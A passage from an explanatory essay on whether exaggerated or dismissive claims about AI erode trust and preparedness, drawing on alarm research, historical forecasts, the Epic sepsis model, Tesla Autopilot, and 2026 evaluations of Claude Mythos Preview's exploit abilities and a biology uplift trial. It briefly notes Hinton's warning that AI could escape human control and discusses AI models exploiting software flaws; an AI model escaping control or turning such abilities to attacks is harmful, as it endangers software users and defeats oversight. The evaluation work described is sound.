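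With other kinds of alarm, people often do stop responding. In Carnation, Washington, residents heard repeated false alarms from an evacuation siren. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. Many workplaces have a similar problem because designers set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies in which the resulting false alarms made operators slower and less likely to respond.

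The cry-wolf effect is probably real, but the evidence is mixed and the size of the effect depends on the setting. It seems easiest to find when people hear the same alarm often and soon learn that it was false. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers heeded collision warnings about equally often despite different false alarm rates. In the paper's own experiment, people ignored the warnings whether they were fairly reliable or not.

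### From tornadoes to AI

One public agency issues many tornado warnings. Each covers a specific place and time, so people soon know whether a tornado came. Warnings of an AI catastrophe are much rarer and often have no date. They come from companies, campaigners and researchers who disagree with one another and often have money or reputations at stake.

Some of these differences should protect AI warnings from the cry-wolf effect. Players in the salting game saw dozens of warnings fail and became only moderately less willing to follow advice. The public has seen few dated predictions of AI catastrophe expire, so it has had little chance to learn how reliable they are. When a warning has no date, people who never believed it may count every quiet year against it, while people who believed it keep waiting. If so, false alarms would divide the audience more than they shrink it.

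People probably react worse to a false alarm when the speaker has something to sell. Some people accuse the Weather Service of lying even though it isn't selling anything. AI companies have products to sell, and few Americans trust them, so a failed warning from the industry is more likely than a failed weather forecast to look like a trick. The experiments on AI messages don't test this, because no participant learned that a warning had been wrong.

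Government officials, the most important audience for AI warnings, may also react differently from the students and households in the weather studies. A family can heed a tornado warning by spending a short time in the basement, but heeding an AI warning may require a government to restrict a whole industry. Officials have staff who can track predictions and examine why one failed, but they also face lobbyists eager to remind them of false alarms.

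The advice to state probabilities carries over best to AI, but with reservations. Players of the game could learn from experience that the probabilities were accurate, whereas AI forecasters can build such a record only for smaller events, not for human extinction. Someone who thinks a 5% risk of catastrophe is worth acting on should also say which precaution it justifies, because players often ignored much higher probabilities when nobody told them what to do.

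*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk instead of predictions that an eruption is coming. Fire danger ratings already work this way, so a high rating isn't wrong just because no fire starts. A similar rating for AI could rise when a model shows a dangerous ability in testing and fall when its developer fixes the problem, which would let the public follow the risk between disasters.

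The same paper points out that missed disasters can damage trust more than false alarms do. In 1976 officials evacuated people living near La Soufrière, a volcano in the Caribbean. The eruption they feared didn't happen, but the evacuation later seemed justified. By contrast, the failures to warn people before eruptions at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism. If people react to AI in the same way, they could stop listening to experts who wrongly deny that it can do something dangerous, as Bowman feared.

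## Earlier cases of exaggeration and dismissal

Historians can follow people's reactions to a claim for decades, much longer than the hour or few weeks an experiment can cover, but they can't rerun events to find out what would have happened without the claim.

### Promises of machine translation

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It could handle only a small set of sentences its builders had prepared it for, but IBM (1954) called the result "an unqualified success." Leon Dostert, the Georgetown scholar behind the project, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one, but he spoke of electronic translation arriving in "five, perhaps three years."

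After about ten years and many grants for machine translation, three US government agencies asked for a review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published its report in 1966. Hutchins (1996) reviews the report in *ALPAC*. The committee considered only the translation of Russian documents for American officials and scientists, and it found no shortage of translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for publication, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation."

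Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be skeptical. But the committee made the machines look worse than its own evidence showed. When 22 translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six noticed no difference. The committee quoted at length one translator who disliked the task. It also noted that the sentences from 1954 read better than the output of newer systems, but this comparison was unfair because the newer systems were translating text that nobody had prepared for them.

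*Language and Machines*, a 1966 report from the National Academy of Sciences, ended most American funding for machine translation for about 20 years. It also convinced the public and many scientists that machine translation was hopeless, though the committee that wrote it had wanted some research to continue "in the name of science." According to a letter printed at the front of the report, officials had worried that people who read it in isolation might stop supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The letter also passes on a recommendation to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the field.

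People have since exaggerated both the waste and the cuts. The committee said the government had spent $20 million on machine translation and related subjects, but Hutchins estimates that only $12 million to $13 million went to American research on translation. Some projects had lost their funding before the report, including Georgetown's, and one at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

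### The Lighthill report

Other AI researchers made much larger promises. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Muehlhauser (2016) checked many such predictions in their original context and concluded that later writers had exaggerated some of them. In 1970, for example, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The same article claimed that a robot called Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

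Muehlhauser's defense of Simon is less convincing. Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser thinks this was milder than it sounds because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* also quotes Simon predicting, in the same year, that machines could replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

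By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and it asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to review the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved of some work on automating particular tasks and on modeling the brain. He saw little value in building general-purpose robots, which researchers hoped would connect the two. One obstacle he stressed was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If a program has ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans.

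Past exaggeration clearly influenced him. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence could arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He replied that it would be wise to compare earlier predictions with what had happened. This is direct evidence of something like a cry-wolf effect in a government adviser, though the earlier predictions were promises rather than warnings.

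Lighthill also dismissed too much, including two tasks that phones now perform. He wrote that recognizing handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" and that the large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted."

An overview in the online edition of Lighthill's report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. One history that Muehlhauser quotes says the government ended its support at all but two universities. Failed predictions were only part of the reason. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the Council steered the supposedly independent review from the start, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong. Agar also argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. According to *Communications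 of the ACM*, the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. Failed promises can give officials a justification for budget cuts they already want to make.

Many accounts call the years after the Lighthill report the first "AI winter," a period of lost faith and funding. Communications of the ACM disputes this. Membership in the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership reflects interest rather than funding, however, and the best-known American laboratories did face tighter budgets. A 1973 law that stopped the military from paying for research without a military purpose may have contributed more to those tighter budgets than the report did. A later column in Communications of the ACM dates the real winter to the collapse of a bubble in expert systems, programs built to copy specialists'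 decisions. Senior researchers had seen the danger, and at a 1984 panel Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could lead to an "AI Winter."

The funding cuts of 1966 and 1973 affected people who were building AI. Hardly anyone was paid to make it safe, so neither case shows what happens to safety budgets when AI falls short of its promises. A similar funding collapse today would slow both the development of dangerous abilities and research on controlling them, so the overall risk could rise or fall.

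The disappointment did make experts less likely to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Muehlhauser found that few did so after about 1973. One search for individual predictions of human-level AI turned up only three made from 1971 to 1992. The mathematician I. J. Good had predicted in 1959 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion," and in 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. Once almost nobody expected such a machine soon, there was little reason to plan for it. The lack of planning probably did little harm at the time, because nobody was close to building one.

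### Rutherford and Szilard

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that talk of using atomic energy was "moonshine." The first artificial nuclear chain reaction took place on December 2, 1942, as the American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction* recounts.

How wrong Rutherford was about atomic energy depends on which version of his words is right. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) quote him in *Nuclear Fission* as limiting his remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge." The summary in the journal Nature omits that limit. According to a biography, he added that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. The first version is accurate, but the last seriously underestimates what was possible.

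The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a physicist's blog post, therefore calls the remark perfectly reasonable as a comment on that method. Rutherford was also tired of exaggeration. One newspaper had responded to the lithium experiment by promising the end of "irksome manual labour," and as early as 1900 a chemist had wondered whether radium would light bicycle lamps. Such promises had been made for more than 30 years, and the people who dismissed them had so far been right.

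If Rutherford did mean to rule out atomic power altogether, he was generalizing from one method. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Germany, read a newspaper report of the speech in London. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, says it set him thinking as he walked, and that an idea came to him as he crossed a street: if a neutron split an atom and released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. In the ideal case, about 80 doublings would split roughly a kilogram of uranium. The BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* notes that he told this story twice with slightly different details, so it is uncertain exactly what part the speech played.

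Szilard couldn't get other physicists interested in his idea of a nuclear chain reaction. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. The physicists had some reason for doubt, because Szilard didn't know which element would work, and his first candidate, beryllium, was wrong. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British navy to keep it secret, because he had read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities.

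Nobody seems to have refused Leo Szilard money because of Rutherford's speech dismissing atomic power, so the speech may have had little effect on preparation. It also isn't clear that a more accurate view would have made the world safer. If physicists everywhere had taken atomic power seriously in 1934, governments, including Nazi Germany's, might have started racing to build a bomb years earlier.

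The discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938 made a bomb much more plausible, but Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 still thought any weapon would be built by the next generation. The United States used two atomic bombs in 1945. That misjudgment was broader than Rutherford's, and these physicists had much better evidence than he did.

People who warn about AI now cite this history. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells how the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction by saying "Nuts!" Asked what he meant, he said it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% wasn't remote. By the rule for acting on warnings, Rabi was right to take a 10% chance seriously, because an atomic bomb could cause enormous loss.

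### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew that this could disrupt pensions, bank accounts and anything else that depended on dates. They knew much less about how often it would stop physical equipment, and some people predicted blackouts and food shortages. By common estimates, governments and companies spent $300 billion or more worldwide on repairs.

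The collapse predicted for January 1, 2000, didn't happen. So little went wrong that many people decided the whole Y2K problem had been a hoax. But there were some real failures. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

The quiet New Year in 2000 is poor evidence of how large the Y2K danger was, because either a small danger or successful repairs could explain it. Systems that nobody repaired are better evidence. The economist John Quiggin has argued that countries and small businesses that did little had few serious problems, which suggests that much of the money spent on repairs was wasted. Engineers who worked on the repairs, such as Martyn Thomas, reply that they found and fixed many faults that would have caused serious failures. Countries that started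 late also relied less on computers and could install software that suppliers had already corrected.

Both sides may be right about different systems. A bank that repaired its account software probably avoided a disaster, while a company that replaced working office equipment just in case may have gained nothing. The warning was also easier to test than most AI warnings, because everyone knew the date and engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke.

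### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version but held back the full one, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abusive messages. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted uncertainty about it. Headline writers turned this into a claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Some researchers joked about their own dangerous models, and others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity or keeping the model from scientists who could have studied it.

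OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published their own copy. Other researchers did show that misuse was possible. One group trained GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used it to submit about 1,000 comments to a government website on a proposed change to Idaho's health program for people with low incomes. Volunteers he tested couldn't tell the fake comments from real ones. He then told the government and withdrew the comments.

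OpenAI was right about what the model could do, but the large-scale harm it worried about didn't happen. The delay lasted only nine months, so even a small chance of serious misuse could justify it.

Opponents of limits on releasing models have often cited GPT-2 as proof that companies exaggerate danger, while supporters cite it as useful practice for more capable systems. It is weak evidence for the first view because later models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in 2026, have very different abilities. The GPT-2 episode is better evidence that headlines can turn a tentative warning into a confident one, and that the source of the warning then gets blamed.

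### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists immediately. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. The forecast had some basis, since programs were then improving very quickly at recognizing images.

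Ten years later, hospitals still want more radiologists. In 2025, American training programs in diagnostic radiology offered about 1,200 places, a record. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using AI widely that year and had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is partly fair, because AI has become very good at reading some kinds of scan. But his advice was about jobs, and radiologists also examine patients, perform procedures and discuss treatment with other doctors. Demand for scans can also grow. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and doctors order twice as many, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

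The advice could have done harm. Training a radiologist takes many years, so a country that had closed its programs in 2016 would now have a shortage it couldn't quickly fix. Some medical students told researchers that AI had put them off the specialty, but training programs kept growing, evidently because the people who run them didn't follow the advice.

Hinton now warns that AI could escape human control, and his critics often bring up his mistaken prediction about radiologists. That mistake is a good reason to doubt his sense of how fast institutions adopt AI, but it has less bearing on whether people could control a very capable system.

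### Why famous mistakes mislead

People remember these cases because somebody was strikingly wrong or seemed to be. Suppose experts make 1,000 claims about new technologies, and 900 are accurate. If one in five wrong claims becomes famous but only one in 100 accurate ones does, people will remember 20 mistakes and nine successes, and will think experts are usually wrong.

The same bias affects the choice between exaggeration and dismissal. Someone who wants governments to prepare for powerful AI can cite Rutherford, and someone who thinks AI is overhyped can cite Hinton. Neither story shows how often such mistakes happen, and people are unlikely to mention a scientist who correctly dismissed an invention that is now forgotten.

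Even a deliberate collection of AI forecasts can be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews. Most early AI papers gave no date at all, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did publish his doubts in 1965. Muehlhauser thinks his criticisms were largely correct, but AI researchers barely answered them. Dreyfus made them harder to answer by often saying that digital computers could never do something when he meant only computers programmed with the methods of the time.

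A fairer sample would include every forecast recorded before its outcome was known, as people scoring AI forecasts have recently tried to do. This is hard for older technologies. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and learned little about their accuracy, because many were too vague to judge and few gave a probability. Even when a forecast was precise, the information needed to check it was often hard to find.

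## Harm from products that fail and from abilities met unprepared

If mistaken beliefs about AI distort safety priorities, we would expect people who overestimate a deployed product to overlook the harm it does by failing, and people who underestimate AI to be unprepared for what it can do. A harmful product confirms either prediction only if somebody misjudged it and the misjudgment led people to neglect a danger they would otherwise have dealt with.

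### Products that don't work

Raji and colleagues argue that even AI's critics often forget to ask whether a product works. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines, few of which considered that AI might not perform as advertised. Auditors of hiring software usually check whether it selects enough people from each protected group but rarely mention whether it picks good workers, so a program that chose applicants at random could pass.

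To show how often this assumption is wrong, they selected 283 cases from a public database of AI controversies, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into four classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No program could do the job | Judging from a face whether someone is a criminal |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out safeguards | An Idaho formula for disability benefits, built after its developers threw out two thirds of the records as faulty |
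| Failures after release | The system meets conditions its developers didn't plan for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | Sellers exaggerate or misdescribe what the product does | A startup's "AI" bookkeeping, which human accountants mostly did by hand |

Only communication failures are overclaims in themselves. Idaho's developers could have made their mistakes without anybody exaggerating. But exaggerated trust can make any failure last longer. In 2015 the company that ran English tests for British visas used voice recognition to look for cheating. It called 58% of 58,459 tests invalid and another 39% questionable. The Home Office started canceling visas even though it couldn't check the method and didn't at first ask an expert. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%.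 If that was the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, the software wrongly failed between about 340 and 10,000 tests.

The 283 cases don't show how often AI fails, because Raji and colleagues deliberately selected failures. Their focus on failure may also have led them to underestimate some abilities, such as writing convincing text, which software now does routinely. In 2022 they wrote that worries about language models producing realistic misinformation centered on "hyped narratives," though they called the threat credible.

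### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a program that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic measured the program's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

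Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction program. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, as they reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. About 70 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The program raised an alarm in nearly 200 of every 1,000 stays, but only about 23 of those involved sepsis, and it missed the other 47 sepsis cases.

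University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and treated it as starting when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program could therefore score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team excluded risk scores produced after a doctor had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to hospitals and patients. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

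Other outside tests of the program produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's figures were therefore about right for some hospitals, but in at least one the program did slightly worse than guessing. A hospital couldn't know how well the program worked there without running its own test.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a clinical definition of sepsis and which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. For the last row of the table, the researchers set each version to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

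| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC in the 2021 Michigan test | 0.63 | – |
| AUC in the 2026 test | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, 2026 test | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Epic's claim about the second version was accurate, but a good AUC can still mislead hospitals because sepsis is rare. In the health system with the best score, about 180 of every 10,000 visits involved sepsis. The program caught 108 of these, but it also flagged about 4% of the other 9,820 visits, or roughly 390 false alarms. Only about one in five flagged patients had sepsis, so staff could easily start ignoring the alarm.

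This case shows that a developer's figures can lead hospitals to trust a weak product, but it does not show how many patients were hurt. A missed alarm does harm only if the alarm would have made a doctor act sooner, and neither study measured that. The correction was also slow, with more than 100 health care organizations still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan test. By contrast, the budget model's example supposed that a government could undo the effects of overclaiming within a year.

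### Cars that still need a driver

Tesla's Autopilot steered the car and controlled its speed, but the driver had to watch the road the whole time. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, reviews 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

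In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds before. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on braking, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Some drivers crashed even while passing Tesla's attention checks.

NHTSA warned that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to overestimate the system's abilities. Competitors generally used words like "assist." In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

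These findings fit the prediction about overclaiming better than the sepsis case does, because they include deaths and a plausible reason for them. But they don't isolate the effect of the name "Autopilot". Tesla's attention checks were weak, and the system stopped steering if the driver tried to adjust the wheel, which discouraged drivers from helping to steer. A driver who fully understood the system could also have become bored and looked away.

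The investigation also doesn't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. To better test the name's effect, researchers could give drivers the same car with the system under different names and record how closely they watch the road.

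Regulators took years to act on Tesla's product names. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla began in May 2021 to advertise a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." The department brought a case in November 2023 and ruled in December 2025 that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Nearly five years after the advertisements began, Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licenses, according to the department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

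The ruling may also have led some customers to a product whose name implies more automation, though it also needs a driver's attention. In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, which, according to Electrek (2026), steered owners toward "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" at $99 a month.

In October, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). American customers still see the old name (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*). Researchers could now compare drivers in Europe and America, though the version Dutch regulators approved is more restricted than the American one.

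NHTSA is still investigating the system. In October 2025, it opened an inquiry into 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, in which cars using the system broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights. Another inquiry covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in glare or other poor visibility. The agency moved that inquiry to a more serious stage in March, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says gaps in Tesla's records may have hidden other crashes.

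### Enforcement against false claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against misleading claims about almost any product. As Raji and colleagues explain, the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive people or that anyone was deceived.

In a recent case, Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text and said it had developed the program using a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the program had learned to classify only academic text. The final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such a product works unless it has reliable evidence at the time, a requirement close to Thais's standard for claims about AI. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit counts this among a string of similar cases. In August 2025, for instance, the FTC accused Air AI of misleading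 customers about how much money its product would earn them.

In December 2025 the FTC canceled an earlier order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. According to Inside Privacy, this was the first result of a White House instruction to review past orders and drop those that unduly burden AI innovation. Parker Poe (2025) explains that the original complaint was mainly about the deceptive text customers might write with a tool that worked well enough to produce it, not about false claims by Rytr. The FTC therefore withdrew from a case about harm from what an AI tool can do, and left the Workado order in place.

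Lawyers disagree about what this means for exaggerated advertising. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* interprets it as a return to traditional deception cases, which would leave false claims about AI as risky as before. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that few earlier orders are safe, because the FTC reopened more cases in 2025 than in any previous year. A presidential order required the agency to publish a policy on deception and AI, which the firm expected in early 2026.

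Even strict enforcement would miss some of the harm described above. Epic could have defended its accuracy figures as correct under its own definition of sepsis, and a company can sell a bad product without making any specific claims about it.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview hype?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model showed "a leap" in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic announced that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so that they could repair their own software. Under this program, called Project Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million of free use.

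Some people suspected that Anthropic's claims about Mythos were a sales pitch. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a critic who complained that outsiders couldn't test the model and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden." Marcus took the danger more seriously and pointed out that AI doesn't need general intelligence to do harm. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had earlier made an alarming video about the model, put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50.

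Independent testing answered part of the complaint. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

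Strong evidence pointed to a jump in AI models' ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure this ability, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic supplied some of the scores, but outside testers, including AISI, supplied others.

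GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on some tests, and skeptics had argued that it was just as good. But some of those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, a mix-up like those Bowman found in research papers. Others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But many of these organizations had also started searching much harder, with free access to the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on using them. The startup AISLE said some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized.

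The software curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, was a harder test. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools already. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious, both of which save people time.

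Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploiting flaws was therefore well supported, but its claim of a leap in finding them went beyond the public evidence. The announcement may well have helped the company's reputation, but that doesn't make it false.

### How ready were defenders?

The surge in recorded flaws suggests that many defenders weren't ready. The flaws predated Mythos Preview, and some had survived for years in heavily tested programs. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Curl's maintainers had much less left to find, which suggests that other organizations could have fixed many flaws earlier with the tools they already had.

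Disbelief in AI's abilities may partly explain the lack of preparation. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that people "were warned, but refused to believe." *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, says models had already shown sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025. Yet according to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, that year's *International AI Safety Report* discussed the risk in largely hypothetical terms. The AI Digest's forecasters had also underestimated AI performance on a security benchmark more than on any other benchmark that Epoch AI scored.

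Cost could explain the neglect just as well. Searching old software for flaws is expensive, so an organization can believe in a danger and still put off the work. Much more of this searching happened once Anthropic offered to pay. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask security teams what they had expected AI to do and compare the answers with their spending.

Accurate beliefs about the trend wouldn't have been enough, either. Someone who projected it perfectly would have expected this level of skill around November 2026, seven months after it arrived, so a defender who planned to finish preparing by then would have been too late.

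The harm from this lack of preparation is harder to document than that from Autopilot. Epoch AI's review describes no wave of attacks using Mythos Preview, though Anthropic had restricted access to the model. As skeptics pointed out, GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, AISI couldn't determine in April whether Mythos Preview could seriously threaten well-defended systems.

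Attacks that use AI do happen, however, and according to Fox they include partly autonomous ones by state-linked groups. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, organizations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The number of victims so far would therefore understate the harm that AI abilities could cause, partly because a precaution may have prevented some of it.

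### A biology warning that outran the evidence

People who warn about AI's abilities can also expect too much. Language models had beaten experts on some written biology tests, which raised fears that they could help beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience.

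The researchers randomly gave 77 participants internet access and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without some of the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks, such as growing cells, that together resemble the process of making a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

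Specialists and superforecasters had expected 27% of participants to succeed with AI and 12% without it. They were too optimistic about both groups, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard laboratory work is. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense for work that depends on seeing how something is done, which written tests don't measure.

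The models may still have helped. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected 2.25, which is inside that range.

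With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. By a rough calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

The trial is also weak evidence about the worst that could happen. Its participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine, so a more skilled user might have gained more. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and let people do the tasks separately, which made the work easier than it would be for someone starting alone.

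Above all, most of the trial used models from before August 2025, and both the models and people's skill at using them have improved since. The researchers caution against using the result to estimate the greatest risk from the latest systems. Someone who cites it as proof that today's AI can't help beginners would repeat the mistake Bowman described. The last session took place in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so the models were already out of date by the time officials could read it.

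## What happened to attention, funding and regulation, 2023 to 2026

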